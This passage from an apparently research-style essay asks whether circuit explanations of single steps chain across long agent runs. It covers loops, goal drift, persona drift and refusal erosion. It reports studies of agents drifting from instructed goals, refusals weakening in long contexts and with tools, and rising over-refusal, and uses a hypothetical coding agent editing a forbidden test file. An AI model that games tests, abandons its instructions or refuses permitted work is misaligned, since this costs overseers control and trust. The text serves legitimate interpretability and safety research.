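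*Why Retrying Fails* (2026) calculates how many more attempts an agent needs when its failed attempts stay in its context. Suppose the first attempt succeeds with probability 0.5 and each later one with probability 0.2. Reaching a 95% chance of success then takes 12 attempts, against 5 if every attempt started afresh. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, concludes that independent compounding is a useful null model but not a confirmed law. Outcomes tend to split into runs that go well and runs that derail completely, and researchers can't yet reliably predict which will happen. An explanation accuracy of 0.99 measured on ordinary steps may therefore not hold for the steps after a mistake, which are often the ones people want explained.

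### What imitation learning suggests about a circuit-based copy

The risk of errors building up is greater when a researcher runs the explanations in place of the model, because this simplified copy then reads contexts that its own mistakes helped produce. Imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert's choices, has the same problem. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that the usual theory assumes the copy will see the same kind of inputs in use as it saw in training, but the copy's actions influence its later inputs.

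Call the original model $\pi$ and the copy $\hat\pi$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the copy chooses a different action from the original on histories that the original produces, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. If $J$ is the total expected cost over $T$ steps, then

$$J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi) \le \varepsilon T^2.$$

If mistakes had no effect on later inputs, the limit would be $\varepsilon T$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 50$, the extra cost is at most 0.5 steps in that case and at most 25 steps when mistakes do affect later inputs.

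*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the square as an inability to get back on track. The copy makes its first error at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$, and if it is lost from then on, it loses the remaining $T-t+1$ steps. The expected loss is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1),$$

which comes to about 10.9 steps out of 50 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, the loss is about 1.3 steps in a run of 50 and 4.9 in a run of 100, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the loss.

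Applying this bound to circuits is an analogy, because Ross and Bagnell analysed learners that train on an expert's behaviour, whereas a circuit-based copy is the original network stripped down. The most important similarity here is that researchers check a circuit on histories from the original's runs and, as with those learners, nothing guarantees its accuracy on other histories. The bound may still be too pessimistic, since it describes a copy that never recovers after departing from the original's behaviour. In a coding environment, a copy can often recover because the test runner keeps reporting which test has failed.

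The penalty also depends on what the researcher wants to know. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) gives a bound proportional to $R\,T\varepsilon$, where $R$ is the most reward a whole run can earn. If every step counts, $R$ equals $T$ and the bound again grows with $T^2$. If the only question is whether the agent ever edits the test file, $R$ is 1, and the copy's probability of doing so differs from the original's by at most about $\varepsilon T$. With 50 steps and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01, that bound is 0.5, which is too loose to be useful for an event with a probability of 0.2. To bring the bound down to 0.02, $\varepsilon$ would have to be about 0.0004.

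Current replacement models often differ from the original on the next token, so they are far from that level of accuracy. Ross and Bagnell's remedy was to train over several episodes of interaction. Researchers could do something similar with circuits by letting the replacement model run, collecting the histories it reaches, and correcting the circuits on those histories.

### How a fixed mechanism produces a loop

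Feedback matters even when the explanation of each step is perfect. The coding agent kept trying much the same repair. Suppose its chance of repeating a failed action is 0.2 at first, then 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9 as repeats fill the context. The probability of five repeats in a row is

$$0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 \approx 0.065.$$

If the probability of repeating had stayed at 0.2, the probability of five repeats in a row would be $0.2^5$, or about 0.0003, which is 200 times smaller. An agent whose probability of repeating stays at 0.9 makes nine more repeats on average before it tries something else.

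The weights stay the same, and only the input changes. A circuit traced at the first failure can correctly explain the 0.2 probability, but repeatedly multiplying 0.2 by itself would wrongly suggest that such loops almost never happen. To explain the loop, a researcher needs to know how the mechanism responds to a context with one repeat, two repeats and so on, and to feed each output into the next context.

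Real models behave much like this. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) repeated a sentence up to 100 times in the input of a language model with 750 million parameters. A single earlier occurrence raised the probability of more than 90% of the sentence's tokens. With further repeats, the probability almost always kept rising until it levelled off. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) reports a significant rise after ten repeats in every language model it tested.

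Copying by induction heads is a likely source of an agent's loops, since the opening tokens of a repeated command match the earlier copy. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes earlier work in which removing heads with strong matching ability eliminated most of a model's ability to learn from examples in its context. In another experiment, copying ability fell almost linearly as researchers removed heads one at a time, starting with the weakest copiers. That suggests nearly every head contributes to copying, so the circuit behind an agent's loop may be large even though its basic operation is simple.

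As a run goes on, an agent has more of its own text to copy. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (Wan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) found that attention to the agent's earlier replies grew steadily with the length of the context, while attention to the user's messages stayed about the same. The tenth token of a reply, for example, attended disproportionately to tokens near the tenth position of earlier replies. Attention weights alone don't prove that this made the agent copy itself, but periodically clearing old rounds reduced the copying. It also raised the average score of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, across eight environments from 54.4 to 68.9.

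In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested whether an error message keeps a model from repeating a failed tool call. The experiments used six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. Each test took a fixed history, added a faulty call and its error message, and compared the call's probability before and after the addition. Among four candidate actions, the failed call's average probability rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Gumaan then replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement and found that the presence of the call's text accounted for 83% of the rise. The call's probability was about 28 times as high after two failures as after one, and about 56 times as high after three. The increase slows down, as in the invented numbers.

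Larger models copy less, so these figures can't be assumed to hold for the best current agents. Loops do still occur in larger models, though. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop as a repeat of an earlier tool call with the same arguments and result. On CodeGym, a benchmark of tasks that need many tool calls, Qwen3-8B looped in 29.0% of its runs when it could see its whole history and in 57.3% when the harness summarised the history. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro also looped, and it failed 48% of the runs with loops, compared with 12% of the others.

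Chen and colleagues also found a result that seems to contradict Gumaan. They copied 300 histories and removed the record of the most recent completed call from each copy. The model repeated that call in 3.3% of samples when the record was present and in 48.8% when it was missing. Here the record made repeats less likely, perhaps because it showed the model that the work was done. Yet a quarter of whole runs with a summarised history still contained a repeat of a call that was in the context word for word. The same kind of text can evidently make repeats more or less likely, so a general rule that agents copy themselves would be unreliable for connecting explanations of single steps. The researcher has to know what the call was and what it returned.

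The feedback an agent receives depends on its environment. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) varied how often a model received a false report of the state of a puzzle. Repeated sequences of actions became less common as the false-report rate rose to 40%, then more common as it rose further. Noise probably reduced repetition by making each new context different from the last. An explanation that covered only the model would miss this effect.

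### Goal drift

Repeating a command is a simple case of an agent following the example of its own past actions. Goal drift, in which an agent gradually departs from the objective in its instructions, may work similarly.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated stock portfolio. In the hardest setting, they gave the agent a lasting goal, such as low carbon emissions, but instructed it to pursue profit until the fund had grown past a threshold. The agent then had to notice that the fund had passed the threshold and return to the lasting goal, while messages from stakeholders urged it to keep pursuing profit. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its instructions for more than 100,000 tokens. The others drifted further from the lasting goal the longer the profit phase lasted.

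To find out why, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift mostly fell, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. In another version, they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies and tool calls with meaningless text. Drift rose with the number of these exchanges, and the agents that drifted most in the original setting tended to drift most here too. Both results fit the idea that agents imitate their own past behavior, but most of the correlations weren't statistically significant, and the researchers call the evidence only suggestive.

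*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in the same simulation. It measured drift at each step as the share of money in the wrong stocks, from 0 to 1. Under pressure from stakeholders, every newer model stayed at about zero for 30 steps. The study then had each newer model continue for ten steps from a 30-step history in which the older GPT-4o mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash inherited the drift and usually made it worse. Models that reason at length before acting resisted better, but only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently recovered. In a harder version with a long period of pursuing the other goal, only GPT-5.1 always returned to zero. Several of the others stated the right goal and put new money into the right stocks, but failed to sell the wrong ones.

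The inserted history didn't change Qwen3-235B's weights, and the model's own runs had looked safe. A researcher who traced circuits at every step of those runs could have explained each decision correctly and found no sign of the problem, because the histories that trigger it never occurred there. This matters wherever one model takes over from another or reads another agent's log. Inserted histories also affected the models differently when the researchers moved the experiment to an emergency room, where agents had to rank patients.

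The coding agent's case is closer to the experiments in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), where agents had to build software features while obeying a constraint in their instructions. The paper identifies three likely causes of violations: how well the constraint fits the model's values, pressure from the surroundings, and accumulated context. Only the last has to build up over the run, and a circuit traced at one step could in principle reveal the other two.

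### Persona drift

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tracked drift inside the network. They recorded the activations of three open models playing 275 characters, from consultants to ghosts. They then subtracted the average of these activations from those of the model behaving normally. This gave a direction, the Assistant Axis, that measures how close a model is to its usual helpful character. Steering a model away from that character made it more willing to adopt other identities.

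Other language models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed near their usual position in coding and writing conversations, but moved steadily away from it in conversations about emotional troubles or the nature of AI. A model's position seems to depend mostly on the latest user message, rather than on a state that builds up inside the model. The content of that message explained 53 to 77% of the variation in the model's position on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. If each message pushed the model a little further along, its content should have predicted the movement well.

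This is fairly encouraging for chaining, because an explanation of how one message sets the model's position would cover most of the drift, provided the researcher also has the messages. It gives little support to the idea, which Kelly wants to test, that models settle into modes that are hard to leave. But the user's messages respond to the model's earlier replies, so the feedback may run through the user. For example, a model that answers a distressed user in a strange voice may get a stranger message back. Earlier text also has some influence of its own. When Lu and colleagues followed a role-playing turn with a harmful question, the model's distance from its usual character in the first turn correlated moderately with how often it gave a harmful answer in the second.

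### Replayed effects and rollout effects

Feedback complicates the field's basic experiment of changing something and seeing what happens. Suppose the coding agent saved the note "the leap-year test may be out of date" to a file at step 12 and rereads the file at step 29. A researcher wants to know how much the note contributed to the edit at step 30.

In a replay, the researcher takes the recorded history, deletes the note wherever it appears, leaves everything else as it was, and measures the probability of the edit. In a rollout, the researcher deletes the note at step 12 and lets the agent carry on from there, so steps 13 to 29 may turn out differently. With $e$ for the edit and $h$ for the history at step 30, the two effects are

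$$\Delta_{\text{replay}} = P(e \mid h) - P(e \mid h_{\text{without note}}),$$

$$\Delta_{\text{rollout}} = \mathbb{E}\big[P(e \mid H)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[P(e \mid H')\big],$$

where $H$ and $H'$ are the histories that the agent reaches at step 30 when it goes on with and without the note.

In the recorded run, the agent wrote at step 21 that the expected value looked wrong. Suppose that if this doubt is in the context, the probability of the edit is 0.25 with the note and 0.20 without it, and that if the doubt is absent, the probability is 0.02 either way. The replay effect is only 0.05, because the replay keeps the doubt in the context even when the note is removed. But the note may have helped cause the doubt. Suppose the agent comes to doubt the test in 80% of continuations with the note and 20% without it. The probability of the edit is then $0.8 \times 0.25 + 0.2 \times 0.02 = 0.204$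 with the note, and $0.2 \times 0.20 + 0.8 \times 0.02 = 0.056$ without it. The rollout effect is about 0.15, three times the replay effect. The rollout effect can also be smaller than the replay effect, for instance if an agent without the note usually rereads the test and reaches the same conclusion.

The replay takes little compute, since the researcher can read the probabilities from the network. Detecting the rollout effect reliably would take roughly 80 runs with the note and 80 without it. Activation patching on a recorded context measures the replay effect, as do attribution graphs when researchers test them on the original prompt. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) also uses replay, freezing an agent's history after the agent has repeated the same action several times and checking whether the next action breaks the loop. The experiments on repetition and drift divide as follows.

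| Experiment | What the researchers fixed | What the model did freely |
|---|---|---|
| Gumaan, probability of a failed call | The whole history | Nothing |
| Chen and colleagues, removing the record of a call | The whole history | One action |
| *MIRAGE-Bench*, repeated actions | The whole history | One action |
| Arike and colleagues, altered histories | The steps before the test phase | Ten steps |
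| Menon and colleagues, inherited histories | The steps before the new model took over | Ten steps |
| Gumaan, comparison of harnesses | The task and the harness | The whole run |
| Chen and colleagues, loop rates | The task and how the harness stores history | The whole run |
| Lu and colleagues, persona drift | The topic and the simulated user's character | The whole conversation |

Gumaan used both methods and got conflicting results on whether deleting failed calls from the context helps. With the history fixed, a failed call had a probability of 0.06 before the failure entered the context, so deleting the failure should help. In free runs, deletion was the worst option tested. When the harness deleted failures, 80% of failed actions exactly repeated an earlier failed action, compared with 31% with the ordinary transcript. The calls in the fixed histories were artificial mistakes that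 the model was unlikely to make. In a free run, the model had produced the failed call itself, and because the software always took the most likely token, the same context produced the same call again. Random sampling would weaken this effect, which may be why clearing old rounds helped in Wan and colleagues' experiments, where the software sampled.

An instruction not to repeat failed calls hardly changed the probability of repeating them in the fixed histories. In free runs, the same instruction raised task success from 42% to 58%, and Gumaan doesn't claim to know why. Both results come from a single model with half a billion parameters on 24 tasks, but they show that effects measured on fixed histories can be a poor guide to what an agent will do.

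Chen and colleagues' training method had more encouraging results. They took moments at which an agent had looped and trained it to prefer the first later action that broke the loop. Each training example covered only one action after a fixed history, but the training reduced looping over whole runs, as intended. In free runs afterwards, Qwen3-8B looped in 6.1% of tasks, down from 57.3%, although it solved hardly any more tasks.

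The repetition example suggests a direct test of chaining. A researcher measures the probability of a repeat on fixed histories with zero to four earlier repeats, multiplies the five probabilities, then runs the agent 1,000 times and counts the runs with five repeats in a row. If the measured probabilities match the invented numbers, the chain predicts about 65 such runs, give or take 15 for chance, while a constant probability of 0.2 predicts fewer than one. Gumaan has not yet tested whether models that score worse on fixed histories also loop more in free runs, and names this as the first experiment to do with better hardware.

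A match would show that probabilities measured one step at a time can be chained. But researchers can measure those probabilities by sampling, without looking inside the network, so circuits would have to predict something more. For example, a researcher might use the copying heads to predict how fast the chance of a repeat will rise for an untested command, and from that the number of loops. For the note at step 12, circuits from the steps in between should predict an effect of about 0.15, not 0.05, before anyone runs the continuations.

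The researcher could also run a circuit-based copy freely beside the original and count how many more steps the copy wastes in runs of 50 and 100 steps. If that number roughly doubles in the longer runs, the copy is recovering from its mistakes. If it nearly quadruples, the copy is failing to get back on course after a mistake.

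## Whether circuits found on short prompts still operate in long contexts

Most known circuits were found on prompts of a few dozen words, but agents read far longer ones. In *ProgramDistill* (2026), a benchmark of coding tasks, the median prompt per step was 47,500 tokens on the simplest tasks and 107,500 on those with the longest series of dependent repairs. Tracing every pass from scratch would avoid this problem, but it would take years for a single run. Chaining explanations across steps is therefore practical only if researchers can recognise known circuits at later steps, which requires those circuits to work in contexts perhaps a thousand times longer than the ones in which they were studied.

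The weights don't change during a run, so every attention head and MLP that exists at step 1 also exists at step 30. But the model may no longer use a component for the same job, or the component's activity may no longer represent the same concept. Suppose a researcher finds, on short prompts, a feature that is active when a user has forbidden something and that makes the forbidden action less likely. At step 30 of the coding agent's run, the feature might be active but have no effect on which file the agent opens, because other parts of the network now determine that. Or it might be active because a log mentions forbidden network ports, which has nothing to do with the programmer's instruction. The original explanation would be wrong about the feature's effect in the first case and about what its activity represents in the second.

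### Whether the model still uses the circuit

Much of the evidence on use comes from a task called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a model should continue with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues found a circuit for this task in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, that uses 26 of its 144 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others use this to steer the "name mover" heads away from "John", so the name movers copy "Mary" to the output.

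Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for every prompt. Their method, ACC++, starts from the score that an attention head gives to a pair of positions and breaks it into parts:

$$x_d^\top \Omega\, x_s = \sum_k \big(x_d^\top u_k\big)\,\sigma_k\,\big(v_k^\top x_s\big).$$

Here $x_d$ and $x_s$ are the vectors at the attending and attended positions, and $\Omega$ is the head's query-key matrix. The directions $u_k$ and $v_k$ come from a standard factorisation of $\Omega$, and $\sigma_k$ is the strength of each pair. Anything an earlier component writes along one of these directions is a candidate signal. ACC++ ranks the candidates by their influence on the head's attention and removes them one at a time, strongest first, until the attention falls below a threshold. It treats the removed signals as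 the cause, then repeats the process for the heads that sent them. The method needs one forward pass and no replacement model, but it can't trace what led an MLP to write a signal. In GPT-2 Small, the average circuit for this task had 85 components.

The researchers applied ACC++ to three small models, GPT-2 Small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. They varied the order of the names and used 15 wordings, then grouped the circuits by how many signals they shared. GPT-2's circuits split cleanly into two clusters, depending on whether the recipient's name came before or after the giver's, and the wording made no clear difference. Pythia's circuits formed many smaller clusters that followed the wording.

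GPT-2 used many of the same heads in both clusters, but those heads received different signals. One name mover, head 9 in layer 9 (counting from zero), received signals that pointed in roughly opposite directions in the two cases. When the recipient came second, the main signal marked the second item in a pair. When the recipient came first, the head relied on more general cues about parallel structure. A list of heads would therefore have hidden this difference, because it would have looked much the same for both kinds of prompt. All these prompts are a sentence or two long, so the study can't show the effect of length. But if swapping two names changes how signals travel through the network, there is little reason to assume that adding 100,000 tokens won't.

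Agents' logs also repeat names more often than test prompts do. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) uses prompts with extra sentences about Mary, so that her name appears three times and John's twice. An algorithm that suppresses the most repeated name would then answer "John". An agent's log may mention the same file fifty times, so it would rarely contain the case the original circuit handles, where one name is repeated and the other is not.

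Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, gives a way to measure how much a circuit changes between versions of a task. Each connection $e$ between components gets a score for its importance,

$$c(e) = \mathbb{E}\big[L(M_{\{e\}}(x), y) - L(M(x), y)\big],$$

where $M$ is the model, $M_{\{e\}}$ is the model with that connection disabled, and $L$ measures performance on a problem $x$ with answer $y$. Sun ranks all the connections by this score for two versions of the task and calculates the correlation between the rankings. A model is circuit-stable if the average correlation between versions stays above a chosen level, however one divides up the task.

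Sun tested Gemma-2 2B on adding two numbers of one to eight digits each, which makes 64 versions of the task. At a correlation cut-off of 0.6, the versions fell into about five families, such as sums with equally long numbers and sums where the first number is longer. Gemma used circuits from different families for an eight-digit number plus a two-digit number and for the same sum in reverse order, although a model that had properly learned addition would treat the two alike. In some cases, its accuracy differed between the two orders by more than 20 percentage points.

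The format of a problem matters even more than the order of its numbers. de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, gave 13 models the same sums in digits and in words. For each format, they found the 1% of MLP units that contributed most to the model's answer, whether or not the answer was right, and measured how much the two sets overlapped.

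| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with the circuit for digits |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 |

The overlap is the number of units the two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. A value of 0.145 means that roughly a quarter of the units in one circuit also belong to the other. Models with more overlap did better on sums written in English (a correlation of 0.75 across the 13 models). The same held for individual problems: answers were almost always wrong when a problem in words barely engaged the circuit for digits, and more likely to be right, though far from certain, when it did engage the circuit. The researchers don't know what the shared units compute. In the model they examined most closely, the model's own uncertainty predicted errors at least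 as well as the circuit did.

Low overlap between a circuit traced in a short prompt and one traced in a long prompt does not establish that the model switched mechanisms, because a model can contain many circuits for the same task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for circuits that perform indirect object identification with the rest of the network switched off, then searched again with a penalty for reusing the first circuit's connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and both got every prompt right, but they shared only 96, or 4.1% of the distinct connections in the two circuits. The researchers found 20 such circuits, and the part common to all of them kept shrinking as they found more. One circuit needed only three connections, and none of the three was indispensable.

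So two searches can return different circuits even for identical prompts. Before attributing a difference between circuits to prompt length, a researcher would have to know how much two searches at the same length agree. The penalty on reuse exaggerates the disagreement, since ordinary searches don't try to avoid earlier results. ACC++ should also be less affected, because it traces what made each head attend where it did rather than searching for a subnetwork sufficient for the task.

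### Whether a direction keeps its meaning

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested whether a direction that separates true from false answers at the start of a conversation still does so at the end. They mainly studied Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They prepared yes/no questions on basic science and on the model itself, half of which had "yes" as the correct answer. They ran the model on each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded its activations at the answer. They then trained a probe on 90% of the questions to tell true answers from false ones. They call the direction defined by the probe's weights the factuality direction.

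To follow the direction over a conversation, they used a margin score:

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\big],$$

where $\phi$ is the probe's score for a question $q_i$ with either the true answer $a_i^+$ or the false answer $a_i^-$. If the probe gives the true answer 3 and the false one −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes these scores to −1 and 2, the question adds −3, and the probe now rates the falsehood as more factual than the truth.

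A short prompt was enough to cause such a reversal. The researchers told the model that it was opposite day and that it should answer every question wrongly, and added two examples, including one in which the Earth was larger than the sun. The margin on held-out science questions became negative, and a direction for ethical answers, fitted in the same way, also flipped. The first probe may have picked up which answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. The researchers therefore refitted the factuality direction on a training set that included opposite-day versions of the questions, and the new direction identified true answers whether or not it was opposite day.

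Even the refitted direction reversed over longer conversations. One was a published conversation about whether the model is conscious. In another, the model explained the spiritual power of chakras and ended up describing itself as a god. For general questions, the margin stayed roughly where it was. For questions on the topic of the conversation, it became negative. The model's answers changed too. Its accuracy on general questions slipped only from 99% to 95%, but on questions about chakras it fell from 78% to zero, and on questions about consciousness from 86% to 36%. (The researchers count it as factual for the model to deny having experiences.)

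Gemma hadn't written either conversation, but the researchers replayed them as though it had. When they repeated the conversation about consciousness live, changing the user's messages only where Gemma's replies made it necessary, the reversal was similar. Another model's log could therefore change the representations of an agent that inherits it, just as a weaker model's history caused goal drift in some models.

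Other experiments suggest that the direction follows the role the model is playing. When the researchers replayed an argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the margin shifted back and forth as the speaker changed. After the conversation about chakras, a single exchange in which the model criticised its own replies partly restored the margin. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun hardly changed it. The effects were weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and nearly absent in the 4-billion one, so larger models may be more affected.

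The researchers also tested steering with a different direction, fitted at the token just before the answer. Adding this direction in an empty context pushed the model towards answering "yes". It had much the same effect after the conversation about consciousness, but after the conversation about chakras it pushed the model towards "no". Testing the intervention only on the consciousness conversation would not have revealed this reversal.

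The results don't prove that the factuality direction caused any answers, because the researchers read it after the answer was already in place. They also used only a few conversations, which they chose to be dramatic. The direction could have meant the same thing throughout, namely what the model's current character would affirm, in which case "factual" was a bad label from the start. Whether the label was wrong from the start or became wrong later, a researcher who carries it from a short prompt to step 30 makes the same mistake. The general questions held steady, but they may be a poor guide to a coding agent's run, where the claim that matters is that the leap-year test is wrong and the agent's context has contained arguments about that test for twenty steps.

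### Refusal as the context grows

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, measured how often agents refuse harmful tasks as their contexts get longer. They used AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks with simulated tools, and padded the contexts with up to 200,000 tokens. With random tokens after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's summary, but only halved according to its detailed results. GPT-5 refused most tasks at every length tested. DeepSeek-V3.1's refusal rate changed little until the context neared the model's 128,000-token limit, then jumped.

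Refusal rates alone are hard to interpret here, because the agents were also becoming unable to complete tasks. Grok's score on harmless tasks fell to zero at 200,000 tokens, so a lower refusal rate didn't mean it was carrying out more harmful ones. The researchers suspect that some of the extra refusals had causes other than safety training. Refusals of harmless questions can also rise with context length. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), Claude Haiku never declined to answer questions with a false premise with 2,000 tokens of context, but declined 70% at 64,000 and 90% at 128,000.

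In the attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features for "can't answer" were distinct from those for harmful requests. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found separate directions for refusing out of ignorance and refusing for safety, and steering along either one changed the reason the model gave. A model that refuses more often in long contexts may therefore be using a different mechanism from the one researchers traced on short harmful prompts.

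Random padding is also a poor imitation of an agent's history. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) concludes that agents' success declines with the number of dependent steps, not with context length, and that success fell faster when the harness limited the context. In *ProgramDistill*, average scores similarly fell from 83% to 23% as the repairs became more deeply dependent, and they kept falling after prompt length had mostly stopped growing.

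Experiments with real interactions find that refusals usually weaken as the interaction goes on. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026), nearly all replies were safe at the start, but only about 45% were safe by the eleventh level of the conversation. The study doesn't attribute this to accumulated context alone, since a later message can look harmless and still pursue the same harmful aim. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in interactions that averaged 14.7 turns. Unsafe outcome rates ranged from 2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 58% for Mistral Large 3, and some failures came only after several safe steps. But unwarranted refusals can also become more frequent. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) found that models refused more as 20-turn conversations about harmless matters went on, even though they saw at most four of their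 earlier replies.

One plausible reason for weaker refusals is that the harmful request becomes a smaller part of what the model reads. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) studied models that handle images as well as text, and found that they refused harmful requests less often as they made more tool calls. Putting the original request and image back into the context made refusals more likely in every model and benchmark tested. This suggests that the refusal mechanism still worked but received a weaker signal.

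*LongGuard* (2026) separated the effect of this kind of dilution from that of length in classifiers that screen text for unsafe content. When harmless filler extended the text from 250 to 32,000 tokens, the share of unsafe samples the classifiers caught fell from 76% to 25%. When repeated copies of the unsafe passage filled the same space, the share fell only from 85% to 68%. Dilution therefore caused most of the drop, but these classifiers are separate safety models, and an agent's own refusals may behave differently.

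Measurements inside the network cover much shorter histories. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five models the same harmful requests in plain chat and with tools available. Between 10% and 52% of the requests a model had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call. The researchers computed a refusal direction from the chat prompts. Activity along this direction was lower with tools in four of the five models, and low activity predicted an unsafe call in all five (AUROC 76% to 86%).

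Restoring the activity to its level in chat, however, eliminated only 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls in four models. In the fifth, Gemma 3 27B, it eliminated 90%, but nearly always because the model stopped calling tools at all. Removing the direction in plain chat made two of the models refuse more, so the direction is at best part of what controls refusal.

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where a signal kept its meaning while the models' use of it changed. When eight models had tools and an instruction to use them, their refusal rates on harmful requests fell by 16 to 84 percentage points. Showing them the tools but telling them to answer in prose accounted for 35% to 88% of the drop. A direction for harmfulness, fitted on chat prompts, still distinguished harmful from harmless requests with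 an AUROC of 76% to 91%. But the models needed a considerably stronger harm signal before they refused, and partly different neurons produced it.

Both studies stop at the model's first response. There is less evidence on the effect of accumulated history, but it is more reassuring. In *ALTSTEER* (2026), a refusal detector that reads the model's activations responded to 93.0% of harmful prompts on their own and 89.5% when one harmless exchange came before them. But one exchange is a very small fraction of a coding agent's history.

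### A catalogue of circuit families

Supporters of chaining can accept that circuits vary but argue that the variation is manageable. GPT-2's circuits for indirect objects formed two clusters across 30 prompt formats, and Sun's 64 kinds of addition formed about five. Franco and colleagues summarise each cluster by the circuit with the smallest average distance from the others. Researchers could collect these typical circuits in a catalogue, with notes on when each applies. If a hundred behaviours had five circuits each, at two hours per circuit, the catalogue would take 1,000 hours. That is a twelfth of the time needed to trace every pass in the coding agent's run, and the catalogue would be useful for other runs too.

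The number of families depends on the cut-off, however. With a cut-off of 0.4, all of Sun's additions belong to one family. Most of the separate families appear between 0.58 and 0.79, and at 1 every version of the task is its own family. A cut-off is useful only if the circuits in a family respond alike to the same intervention, and nobody can choose such a cut-off from the correlations alone.

The catalogue would also have to be redone for every model, since GPT-2's circuits varied with the order of names and Pythia's with the wording. If ten properties of a context each split the circuits in two, independently of the others, a single behaviour would have $2^{10}$, or 1,024, families. GPT-2's circuits didn't vary with wording, which suggests that many properties won't matter, but length and the presence of tool results could.

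A researcher would then have to recognise which entry applies at step 30. The arithmetic study suggests checking this by measuring how strongly the pass engages the catalogued circuit. Low engagement would be a good reason to run a new trace of the pass. High engagement would be weaker evidence that the entry applies, because models often engaged the circuit for digits and still got the sum wrong.

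### Testing one circuit at three lengths

Researchers could directly test whether a circuit still operates in long contexts by intervening on it at 100, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens of real agent history. For the coding agent, a suitable circuit would be the components through which the programmer's prohibition makes the agent less likely to open the test file. Researchers would identify these components on prompts of about 100 tokens and fix the list before looking at anything longer. They would then place the same decision at the end of longer histories from recorded runs, with the prohibition still in the context.

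At each length $n$, the researcher replaces the activations of these components with those from a copy of the context without the prohibition. If $p_n$ is the normal probability that the agent opens the test file, and $p'_n$ is the probability after the replacement, the effect is

$$\Delta_n = \log\frac{p'_n}{1-p'_n} - \log\frac{p_n}{1-p_n}.$$

Log-odds are better than plain probabilities here because the baseline may differ greatly between context lengths. Suppose the replacement raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.20 at 100 tokens, an effect of 2.5 in log-odds. If it raises the probability only from 0.20 to 0.22 at 100,000 tokens, the effect is 0.12, and the circuit barely restrains the agent at that length.

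To find out why, the researcher can insert the activations from the 100-token prompt into the long context. If the agent becomes reluctant again, the circuit still works but receives a weaker signal from the prohibition, as seems to happen with diluted requests. If nothing changes, other components now determine the decision. If the agent becomes more likely to open the file, the activations now have the opposite effect, as the steering direction did after the conversation about chakras.

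The test has to intervene on the heads, because where they attend may not show whether the model relies on them. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026), switching off the heads that looked like name movers improved one model's accuracy at identifying indirect objects by 7 percentage points, while switching off heads that attend to the previous token cut it by 82 points. The researcher should also run the test on padded contexts of the same lengths, to separate the effect of length from that of the agent's own history. A further comparison should use an equal number of randomly chosen components.

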